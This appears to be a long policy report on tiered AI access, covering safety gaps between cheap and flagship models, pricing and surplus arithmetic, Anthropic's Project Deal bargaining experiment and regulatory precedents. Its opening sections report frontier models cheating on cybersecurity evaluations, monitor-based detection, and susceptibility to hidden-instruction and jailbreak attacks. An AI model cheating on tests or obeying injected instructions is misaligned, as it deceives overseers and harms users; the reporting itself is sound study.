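A low cheating rate is no guide to a model's other properties. Google's newest models cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

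The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether more capable models cheat more. In July 2026, it reported results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions to find attempts to break the rules. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate showed no clear trend with ability (AISI, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). AISI concludes that training methods, including training for alignment, substantially affect cheating.

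That conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence about small models because all five models it tested were frontier models. With only five models, nothing short of a perfect ordering by ability would have been statistically significant. AISI also calls its rates lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. The models were little help in finding these attempts, and when asked about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time.

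OpenAI's flagships have had both very high and very low cheating rates. In June, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later flagship, has the lowest rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved, but they make it unlikely that size alone keeps a flagship from cheating.

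### Lighter tests for smaller models

A provider may test a small model less thoroughly than its flagship. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities. It left out the additional tests with human experts and participants because, it says, Haiku 5.5 "is not at the frontier". On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5.

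Skipping a trial with human participants probably made no difference to Haiku 5.5's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make known weapons of these kinds, so it applies the same filters as for Opus 5. A trial could only have confirmed that those filters were needed.

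The shortcut matters more for the next threshold, which concerns new weapons. Anthropic judged that Haiku 5.5 falls short of it because Haiku is weaker than Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none of which meets it. This assumes that a model weaker overall is weaker at every relevant skill. Haiku 5.5 is a small counterexample, because it beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic replies that Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences and did poorly on longer research tasks. That is a reasonable answer for this skill, but broader tests would be needed to find out whether Haiku beats stronger models at others.

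In 2025, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 lighter testing and lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. It used automated tests to rule out the need for the stricter safeguards, explaining that Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model. The model's results were similar to those of Sonnet 4, which already had the lighter safeguards.

OpenAI has given some of its cheaper models the same risk ratings as its flagships. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol, Terra and Luna as "High" risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, with safeguards adapted to each model. GPT-6.2 Sol shares Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and "High" rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Only Astra is rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Equal ratings don't prove that the models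 were tested equally, but a provider that gives them can't use a low price to justify weaker protection.

If a model is less capable, a provider can justify fewer tests of what it is able to do, but the results on hidden instructions show that this does not justify fewer tests of how it behaves. When a regulator finds that a provider left out a test, it should ask whether any result would have changed the safeguards.

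### Size or training effort

A cheaper model may be both smaller and less carefully trained, and providers seldom publish details of either, so a gap in test scores between tiers is not enough to identify the cause. Changes in scores between generations of the same tier are some evidence, although the model's size may have changed too.

The odds of a successful attack using hidden instructions were about 5 to 1 with Haiku 4.5 and 1 to 13 with Haiku 5.5 a year later, a 65-fold drop. With Opus 5.5 they are 1 to 99, lower by another factor of 7.6. Better training probably accounts for most of the improvement between the Haiku models, since Haiku remained the small model in the range. The gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 may be due to size, particularly in screen-based work, but Anthropic could also have trained Opus more heavily against such attacks.

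Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend mainly on training effort. The four Claude models' results do not follow the order of their prices, and the small GPT-5.6 model does nearly as well as its flagship. Older research on open models suggests the same. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested 59 models from 15 families with 12 kinds of attack. For 61% of the models, attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. More than a third of the models answered over half of plainly harmful questions when asked directly. Vulnerability was more closely related to training data and methods than to size. For example, models trained only on example answers mostly resisted attacks better than counterparts that were then also trained on people's preferences between answers.

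All 59 models had 5 billion parameters or fewer, so the study cannot show how a small commercial model compares with a flagship. Its high failure rates are also a poor guide to Haiku or Luna, whose developers have put far more work into safety. The failure rates are still relevant to a buyer who plans to run a tiny open model on a phone, which may not have room for a good filter.

Factual accuracy and the ability to sabotage work unnoticed both seem to rise with a model's general ability, which makes larger models safer in the first respect and more dangerous in the second. Cheating appears to depend more on training, since it fell from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 tied with Fable 5.2. Either general ability or training could explain the gap between Hydrogen and Neon and the small gaps between GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra. The cause is also unclear for honesty under pressure, where Sonnet 5.5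 did better than the larger Opus 5.5 but worse than its own predecessor. A developer could separate the two causes by giving a small and a large model the same safety training and testing both before adding any filters. An outsider would need the developer's training records to separate them.

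## Who gains and who loses from tiered access

Whether tiering helps or harms buyers depends on what the seller would offer without it. Tiers tend to harm buyers when everyone would otherwise get the full model. They tend to help when a single version would cost more than most people would pay, because a cheap model can be worse than the flagship in every respect and still be better than none. People can also lose by bargaining against someone who has a better model. When Anthropic tested this with real goods, the people with the weaker model mostly did not notice their disadvantage.

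### What the seller would offer instead

In the earlier example, a company's full model is worth $100 a month to professionals and $30 to casual users, while its light model is worth $40 to professionals and $20 to casual users. The full model costs $10 to serve and the light model costs $2. Total surplus is the value buyers get from the service minus the cost of supplying it. For a given set of sales, prices only divide this surplus between the buyers and the company.

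| Customers and offer | Company | Professionals | Casual users | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 professionals, full model only at $30 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $0 | $3,400 |
| 20 professionals, two versions | $2,840 | $400 | $0 | $3,240 |
| 30 professionals, full model only at $100 | $2,700 | $0 | $0 | $2,700 |
| 30 professionals, two versions | $3,360 | $600 | $0 | $3,960 |
| 30 professionals, two versions, light model costs $10 | $2,800 | $600 | $0 | $3,400 |

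Casual users gain nothing in any row, because they either buy nothing or pay exactly what the product is worth to them. Real casual users value the product differently, so some would gain.

When 20 of the 100 customers are professionals, the company's best single offer is the full model at $30, which everyone buys. Tiering moves the 80 casual users to the light model, which costs $8 less to serve but is worth $10 less to them, so the combined benefit to the company and its customers falls by $2 per casual user, or $160 in total. The professionals together lose $1,000, most of which goes to the company.

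With 30 professionals, a company that could sell only one version would charge $100 and give up the 70 casual users. Tiering brings in all the casual users and cuts the professionals' price to $80. The total rises by $1,260, and nobody loses.

The result changes when the number of professionals rises from 22 to 23, because the best single price jumps from $30 to $100. An outsider would rarely know the mix of customers that precisely. The price the company charged before it had a light version, or the prices similar companies charge when they sell only one version, are better evidence.

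The last row of the table describes a damaged good, since the light model costs as much to serve as the full one. But with 30 professionals, nobody is worse off than under the single $100 offer, as each professional saves $20 and the company earns $100 more. If the company cut both prices by 50 cents, casual users would gain too, and it would still earn $2,750, more than the $2,700 from one version. With 20 professionals, though, the same damaged version would reduce the total from $3,400 to $2,600. A regulator who proves that a company damaged its cheap version on purpose therefore still has to work out whether buyers would be better off without that version.

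These totals leave out the cost of training. Suppose training costs $2,500 a month. With 20 professionals, a single version earns $2,000, which doesn't cover that cost, while two versions earn $2,840, which does. If the company could not sell in tiers, it would not develop the model, and a net surplus of $740 would be lost. Less drastically, it might develop a worse model and sell it to more people, as in Dall'Ara and Sartori's theory.

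Competition can matter more to buyers than tiering does. When an open-weight rival to the light model forces the price of the full model down to $62, the total surplus with 20 professionals is still $3,240, but buyers receive $2,200 of it instead of $400.

### The output test

Charging different groups different prices can raise total surplus only if the seller ends up selling more units in total. Schmalensee (1981) showed this in *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination*, and Hal Varian proved it more generally in 1985. Higher output does not guarantee that total surplus rises.

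Suppose a company sells the same AI plan in two countries, and serving a customer costs nothing. At a price of p dollars a month, 100 − p thousand people buy it in the richer country and 60 − p thousand in the poorer one. The most profitable single price is $40, which attracts 60,000 buyers in the richer country and 20,000 in the poorer one. With separate prices, the company charges $50 and $30, and sells 50,000 and 30,000 plans. Total sales are still 80,000, but 10,000 people in the richer country who value the plan at $40 to $50 no longer buy it, while 10,000 in the poorer country who value it at $30 to $40 now do. Total surplus therefore falls by $100,000 a month.

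If demand in the poorer country is only (40 − p) thousand, the most profitable single price is $50, and nobody there buys. A separate price of $20 brings in 20,000 people there without affecting anyone in the richer country. Total sales rise, and total surplus increases by $600,000.

The test counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. In the first case, buyers in the poorer country gain $250,000 from separate prices and the company gains $200,000, while buyers in the richer country lose $550,000. A regulator who gives a dollar for buyers in the poorer country more than 1.4 times the weight of anyone else's would approve of the separate prices, even though total sales don't change.

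The output test is much weaker when the versions differ in quality. Suppose the full model costs $15 to serve instead of $10, and there are 20 professionals. The best single offer is now the light model at $20, and all 100 customers buy it. If the company adds the full model at $80, it still has 100 customers, but the total surplus rises from $2,200 to $3,140 because the professionals now use a model that suits them. Counting subscriptions misses this entire gain, and counting tokens would not fix the problem, since a professional may get far more value than a casual user from the same extra quality.

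The test also assumes that all groups cost the same to serve. When costs differ, prices that reflect them can increase total surplus even if sales fall. The output test is therefore useful for judging a regional discount on an identical plan, but it is of little use for judging a line-up with an eighty-fold range in price and a similar range of possible running costs.

### Who pays and who uses the free versions

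Most people who use AI do not pay for it. In early December 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had reported more than 50 million subscribers in February, but that number left out business plans, which had more than 9 million paying users at the time, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting both groups, the number of paying users grew by about 70% between February and December, and their share of weekly users rose from roughly 6.6% to 8.3%.

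American households with higher incomes are more likely to pay for AI. Consumer Edge, a company that analyses card spending, found that about 5% of cardholders with incomes above $150,000 paid for an AI service in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.4% to 3.7% in the lower income groups. The share who paid roughly doubled in every group in a year. The gap between the highest and lowest groups therefore grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but the highest earners remained a little more than twice as likely to pay as the lowest earners.

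Bank records also show that few households pay for AI. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) puts the share at about 3% of Bank of America's customer households, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC Bank estimate of 2%. Bowley and Wadford found that households earning more than $125,000 were the largest group of payers, but median spending was growing fastest among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. Consumer Edge's figures exclude employer-paid subscriptions, which probably makes the income gap in access look smaller than it is, because office jobs that come with AI tools tend to pay well. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, people with employer-paid plans were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, and people who paid for their own plans fell in between. Some of that difference must arise because employers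 buy plans for the staff who need them.

The choice of service also varies with income. In March and April 2026, Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos asked roughly 5,000 American adults which services they had used in the past week.

| Service | Users with household income under $50,000 | Users with household income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.4% | 79.8% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14.6% | 63.7% |
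| ChatGPT | 17.2% | 60.3% |
| Grok | 21.6% | 56.2% |
| Google Gemini | 19.6% | 55.9% |
| Meta AI | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |

Only 201 people in the sample used Claude, but its lead over the other services is too large to be due to chance. The figures combine free and paid users, so they do not show who uses which tier. They suggest that looking at only one company's tiers understates inequality, because many poorer users choose a different company. Price may not be the reason, since Claude attracts programmers, Copilot comes with office software, and Meta builds its assistant into social apps that people of all incomes use.

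About half of American adults don't use chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that six in ten of these non-users cited lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. The survey did not include price among its five possible reasons, so these results don't show how many people price keeps away. Because free plans exist, price is more likely to keep people from using a good model than from using AI at all.

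### Cheap plans and advertising

Almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to data reported by the technology news site The Decoder when the service had about 900 million users. A $20 monthly plan costs 0.4% of a $60,000 annual income but 10% of a $2,400 income. ChatGPT Go, which OpenAI offers for about $5 a month in markets such as India, would cost 2.5% of the lower income.

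OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and countries with low levels of human development. OpenAI credits its free and Go plans with providing low-cost access there. But relative growth is easier from a small base, and OpenAI does not report the share of each country's users on each plan.

People who pay for the same plan don't use it equally. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the typical user, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Leading countries used three times as much per subscriber as lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* similarly suggests that paying users in India have closed much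 of the gap in advanced use.

These results are weak evidence about most people in those countries. The comparison leaves out everyone on a free plan, and those who pay may be unusually keen users because, as OpenAI acknowledges, $20 is a larger share of income in poorer markets. The comparison does show that access to a better tier doesn't by itself lead people to use what it offers. Even among active users of ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

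Advertising pays for part of the free tier. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. At list prices, $1 buys about 330 of the law firm's short contract summaries on GPT-6 Luna, but only four on GPT-6.2 Astra.

Advertising revenue per user also varies widely between countries. The Decoder reports that Pinterest earned $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere. If ChatGPT's advertising revenue were split in the same proportion, a North American user would bring in about $8 a year and a user elsewhere about 22 cents, which wouldn't pay for even one summary on Astra. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list prices, which include a profit margin, but advertising still could not fund much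 flagship use outside rich countries. Without a small model, most free users would probably get a few flagship answers a month or no service at all.

### How long cheap versions stay behind

Free users may get a flagship's abilities later, when small models have caught up. To measure the lag for one ability, an evaluator takes the flagship's score at its release and finds the date when a free or cheap version first matches it. The lag will differ from one ability to another.

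OpenAI released o3, then a flagship reasoning model, in April 2025. The small GPT-5.6 Luna later matched its score on the science test that Roodman and Bye cite. On 10 August 2026, OpenAI made Luna the default model for free users, removed the limit on their text chats and added a "Think" button for deeper reasoning, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026). Free users therefore waited at most about 16 months for o3's level of performance on this test, provided that the free version of Luna reasons as much as the version tested.

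Results from one test and one company are not enough to establish a general lag. Developers may also train small models on material that resembles well-known tests, so the models' scores can catch up before their performance in ordinary work does. The lag also varies by ability. GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matched Astra at programming on the day both came out, but Claude Haiku 5.5 is still far easier to manipulate with hidden instructions than Opus 5.5. Abilities that a provider reserves for vetted users may never reach the free tier.

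A constant lag also means that free users never catch up, since a new flagship arrives before the small model matches the old one. For many purposes this does little harm. A student who gets a good explanation of photosynthesis from a free model is not harmed if a classmate gets a slightly better one, but might lose out if the two are competing for a university place.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment on trading between people with unequal models. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about belongings they wanted to sell, things they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Each person then got a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could step in once trading began.

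Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants learned how the runs differed and which one counted only after completing a survey. The run that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants exchanged the goods.

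The next table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
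| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12% or 13% of the price to both buyers and sellers. A second method gave a similar result. Opus got $3.64 more on average across 44 items that it sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. In the run that counted, the average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, someone with Haiku would have lost about $14 on prices alone.

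Anthropic also reports that Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two sets of deals included different items. The estimates in the table are more reliable because they compare prices for the same item.

Participants rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to fair. But if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages could hide unfairness, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out.

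Participants also ranked the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This preference was not statistically significant, which would have required at least 20 of the 28 to agree. The survey therefore shows that the disadvantage was not obvious to the people who had it, but it doesn't show that they were indifferent to it. They had no easy way to notice it, since a buyer who pays $20 for a lamp doesn't see that a better agent would have paid $17.55.

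Instructions about bargaining style made less difference than the choice of model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect of aggression was not significant. Asking for aggressive bargaining had no significant effect on buyers' prices either. Anthropic notes that these results are somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

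The experiment has several limits. The participants were volunteers from one company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and some cared more about seeming nice than about the price. Anthropic was testing its own products. It assigned models at random but not deals, so the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents simply found better opportunities. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and nobody knows whether the gap between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 is larger or smaller.

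### A better agent as an arms race

The extra $2.68 that an Opus seller gets for an item is a transfer from the buyer, so it adds nothing to total surplus. The extra deals Opus agents made could add to it, but some of those deals may otherwise have gone to someone else. Stronger agents did not obviously increase the total amount of trade. The run that counted, with only Opus agents, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199.

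If the two price effects add together, as Anthropic assumes in its estimates, the average price differs from the average between two Haiku agents as follows.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | No change | $2.45 lower |
| Opus seller | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

If the better model, Opus, costs each side an extra $1 per deal, the seller gains by upgrading whatever the buyer does, and so does the buyer. Once both have upgraded, the price is within 23 cents of what it was before, but together they have paid an extra $2. Only the AI company benefits, unless Opus also finds them better matches or saves them time.

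This gives a provider a reason to sell the better model to both sides and to advertise the danger of being without it. It also means customers' willingness to pay overstates the model's value to society, since part of what they pay for is an advantage over other customers. The surplus calculations for professionals and casual users leave out this effect because the customers in that example don't compete with each other.

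### Independent tests of unequal agents

Other researchers have found similar advantages in simulated markets. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller did not. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini, the larger model earned more in either role:

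| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |

The two sides together earned about $1,500 in both cases, and mixed pairs earned about as much in total as matched ones. As in Project Deal, the stronger model mainly took a larger share of the total. GPT-5.2 did this partly by holding out longer as a seller.

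*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same pattern within Alibaba's Qwen family, where models with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But when the seller was GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, the price reductions that the best and worst buyers negotiated differed by only 2.6%. A better agent may therefore be less of an advantage against a poor bargainer than against a good one.

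A higher tier does not reliably give an advantage against another company's model. In Liang and Xu's contests between flagships, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. The results also depended on the agents' instructions, which included a number for how much each agent would lose from delay. Both sides knew these numbers. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's average share ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on the numbers, while the choice of model changed it by up to about 17 points. Someone with a cheap agent might recover part of the disadvantage by instructing it to wait, although a real opponent wouldn't necessarily believe that the agent had little to lose by waiting.

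Letting users set the opening offer may be another inexpensive remedy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal, and that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. One sale in Project Deal fits this explanation. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several people bid, while Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35. If the opening price explains much of the gap, a user who sets it could get much of the benefit of a better model for free.

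A weak agent can lose money even when its opponent is no stronger. In Liang and Xu's tests of models against copies of themselves, the cheapest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the flagships. Two older models that do not reason before answering caused nearly all of these failures. The third cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, had a rate of 2.9%. Current small models that reason may therefore be much safer than the group's average suggests.

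Better models may still accept some bad deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that frontier models also accepted deals that left them worse off and failed to walk away when no good deal was possible. Liang and Xu gave their agents the profit formulas and told them to reject losses, which may explain the difference. The 2026 training study also found that weaker models did better only on high-value items, which left more room for mistakes. If that holds in real markets, people with cheap agents would do worst on low-margin trades.

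### Gains from one's own model and losses to someone else's

People on a low tier gain from having a model but lose because others have better ones, so an evaluator has to count both effects. Suppose a free plan saves its user $15 a month on everyday tasks, but the user loses $2.50 on each trade with someone who has a better agent. With four such trades a month, the user is $5 better off than if nobody had AI. With six, the losses cancel out the savings. A neighbour without AI who makes the same four trades and loses as much on each is $10 worse off.

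People who bargain without an agent may lose to AI, though not always. In one scenario from *PieArena* (2026), a set of simulated negotiations, people bargaining against a model got 39.7% of the surplus (confidence interval 35.5% to 44.2%). In another, about hiring, they got 53.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents, but also argues that agents could protect people from the online platforms that now have great power over them. Both could happen at once. A cheap agent that finds a lower fare or cancels an unwanted subscription helps its user against a company that already had the advantage, even if a richer user's agent does it better. But the same user, with the same agent, could do worse than before when negotiating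 with a landlord who used to bargain unaided and now has an agent that runs on a flagship model.

In schools and clinics, a trial with three groups could measure both how much free access helps people and how far they fall behind those who pay. Researchers would randomly give students a free model, a paid one or none, and compare their exam results. Suppose the free model raises scores by three points and the paid one by five. Free users have learned more than they would have without AI, but they score two points below classmates who pay, which puts them at a disadvantage if the exam decides who gets a fixed number of university places. The researchers should measure exam results, or correct diagnoses in a clinic, rather than satisfaction, because Project Deal's participants were about equally satisfied with the better model and the worse one.

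## Rules on price, access and disclosure

Governments have long dealt with unequal access to services. They have made telephone companies treat customers alike, subsidised basic service, restricted discounts that favour one business over its competitors, and pressed drug companies to charge poor countries less. Most of these rules don't fit AI well, often because they were designed for one standard product and AI companies sell several. Two lessons apply better. Competition usually lowers prices more than a seller's own discounts do, and customers need to know which product they received.

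### Equal terms for telephone customers

The US Communications Act of 1934 makes telephone companies common carriers, which must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request. Their charges must be "just and reasonable", and section 202 bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination". Carriers also had to file their prices with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and charge those prices. A business could still pay more for a line than a household, but a carrier could not secretly give one bank a better rate than a competing bank for the same service.

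Public price lists let rivals see and match each other's prices. In 1996, the FCC stopped most long-distance carriers from filing their prices, partly because it thought filing helped them coordinate. AI companies already publish their API prices, so requiring them to file prices would mainly expose their negotiated contracts with large customers.

A ban on unreasonable discrimination would not affect the price gap between Claude Haiku and Claude Fable, since anyone can buy either. It would matter more for versions that some customers cannot buy. A provider that had to publish its criteria, apply them to its own competitors and give reasons for each refusal would find it harder to favour important customers. The duty to serve everyone fits less well, because Anthropic restricts Mythos over what a customer might do with it, whereas a telephone company had little reason to fear what its callers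 would say.

### The dispute over internet traffic

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to CFO Dive, its supporters want to stop providers from varying speeds, blocking sites or favouring some over others. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, reversed them in 2018 and tried to restore them in April 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck them down on 2 January 2025. It held that broadband is an "information service", not a "telecommunications service", so the FCC lacks the authority to impose the rules without action by Congress (Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025)).

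The FCC's earlier reversals had survived in court because judges deferred to expert agencies when a law was ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* explains. The federal rules were in force for only about three of the ten years, so their effect is hard to measure. State laws remain, and they can affect customers in other states. In 2021, AT&T blamed California's law when it ended nationwide a program that exempted some video from data limits.

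The court's reasoning would make it hard for the FCC to regulate AI models as common carriers. American law defines an information service partly as a capability for "generating" and "processing" information, which fits chatbots even better than it fits broadband.

The European Union's open internet regulation of 2015 lets providers sell different speeds and data volumes at different prices but requires them to treat the traffic itself equally. The main dispute was over zero-rating, in which data used by some apps does not count towards a customer's limit. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against two Telenor packages in Hungary that kept chosen apps at full speed after the customer had used up the allowance, while slowing or blocking everything else. In 2021, in cases about Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, the court found that zero-rating chosen apps is itself unequal treatment. The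 German regulator then ordered both companies to withdraw their offers, which gave competing apps an equal chance but took away free traffic that some customers liked.

Applied to AI, the European distinction would allow Anthropic to sell five times the usage for five times the price, but would not allow a provider to exempt its own programming tool from a weekly limit while counting the same model's use through a rival's tool. A regulator could apply that test without deciding how large the gap between tiers should be.

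### How a limit on the price gap can end the cheap version

A stricter rule might ban tiers or limit the gap between them. Either can hurt the people it is meant to help, because the seller will reset its prices after the rule takes effect.

The company from the earlier examples has 100 customers, a mix of professionals and casual users. It sells a light model at $20 and a full model at $80. Suppose a new rule caps the price of the full model at twice the price of the light one.

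| Customers | Company's best response | Light model | Full model | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 professionals, 80 casual users | Cut the price of the full model | $20 | $40 | $2,840 | $2,040 |
| 30 professionals, 70 casual users | Raise both prices | $50 | $100 | $3,360 | $2,700 |

With 20 professionals, the rule works well, since casual users pay the same as before and professionals pay half as much. With 30 professionals, the company would earn $2,160 by obeying the rule at the old light price, so it raises both prices instead. The light model stays on the price list at $50, but nobody buys it, since it is worth only $20 to a casual user and $40 to a professional. All 70 casual users lose access, and professionals pay $20 more. The company switches to these higher prices at 24 professionals.

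The effect of an outright ban on tiers also depends on how many professionals there are. In the earlier comparison, casual users pay $30 for the full model if there are 20 professionals but lose access if there are 30. A government considering either rule should estimate what single price the company would charge and how many people would stop buying at that price. A competing open-weight model would reduce the danger to casual users, because they could switch to it.

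### Discounts between competing businesses

The Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 protects small businesses from suppliers that give better prices to larger competitors. Section 2(a) generally prohibits price discrimination between purchasers of "commodities of like grade and quality" where it would harm competition, as Clifford Chance's *Federal Trade Commission Revives Anti-Price-Discrimination Statute* (2024) explains.

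The Act almost certainly does not cover AI sold by subscription or by the token. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guide *Price Discrimination*, the Act applies only to sales of commodities, not to services or leased goods. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT pay to use a model but don't own a copy of it.

Suppose two law firms compete for the same clients, and one negotiates half-price access to Fable. It pays 12 cents for a contract summary that costs the other 24. The second firm has no claim under this Act because Fable is a service. If Fable were a physical good, the firm might have a claim, but it would have to show a reasonable possibility of injury to competition. The seller could respond that the first firm was cheaper to supply, or that it had cut the price in good faith to match another seller's offer.

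Even if the Act were extended to services, it would still not cover most tiers, because Haiku and Fable are not of like grade and quality. It is harder to say whether it would cover a damaged good. In 1966, the Supreme Court held that a company's branded and unbranded milk were of like grade because they were physically the same, despite their different labels. By that reasoning, two AI plans that run the same model with the same settings might be of like grade, but a plan with a feature removed might not be.

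The FTC's December 2024 suit against the alcohol distributor Southern Glazer's was its first under the Robinson-Patman Act in 24 years. After the change of administration, the agency dropped a second case but kept the first, and private suits continued (McCarter & English's *Robinson-Patman Act Case Roundup*). Critics have long argued that the Act discourages discounts that would reach consumers. The same objection would apply to AI, where large customers can often get lower prices by threatening to switch providers. A narrower rule could require equal terms only where a provider sells to businesses that compete with each other or with the provider itself. Project Deal, in which the better model's advantage came mostly at the other side's expense, suggests that unequal terms matter most among such rivals.

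### Subsidised basic service

Lifeline, an American programme that began in 1985, takes $9.25 a month off the telephone or internet bill of a low-income household, and more on tribal lands. The money comes from the Universal Service Fund, which also supports rural networks, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into the fund and usually pass the charge on to their customers. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in June 2025.

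The charge applies to a shrinking pool of revenue, since people now make fewer conventional long-distance calls. It rose from less than 10% of that revenue in 2003 to more than a third in 2025. Lifeline has also subsidised people who may not qualify. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not confirm the eligibility of 1.2 million of the 3.5 million subscribers it checked.

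Some of the money also goes to households that would have bought the service anyway. If 1,000 households receive $9.25 a month and 100 of them would otherwise have gone without, the subsidy costs $92.50 a month for each household it adds. An AI subsidy could cost more per new user, because free plans already exist and most Americans who avoid chatbots say they aren't interested. It would have to aim at improving access for people who already have some.

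That raises the problem of what counts as basic. The law behind the fund defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service, so regulators can update it. An AI programme would need the same flexibility, because a list of approved models would be out of date within months. A voucher avoids the need for a list by letting people choose their own models. At API prices, $9.25 would pay for 38 of the law firm's short contract summaries on Fable or about 3,080 on Haiku. Most students would probably do better with the cheap model and an occasional expensive answer than with a fixed subscription to either.

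### Lower medicine prices for poorer countries

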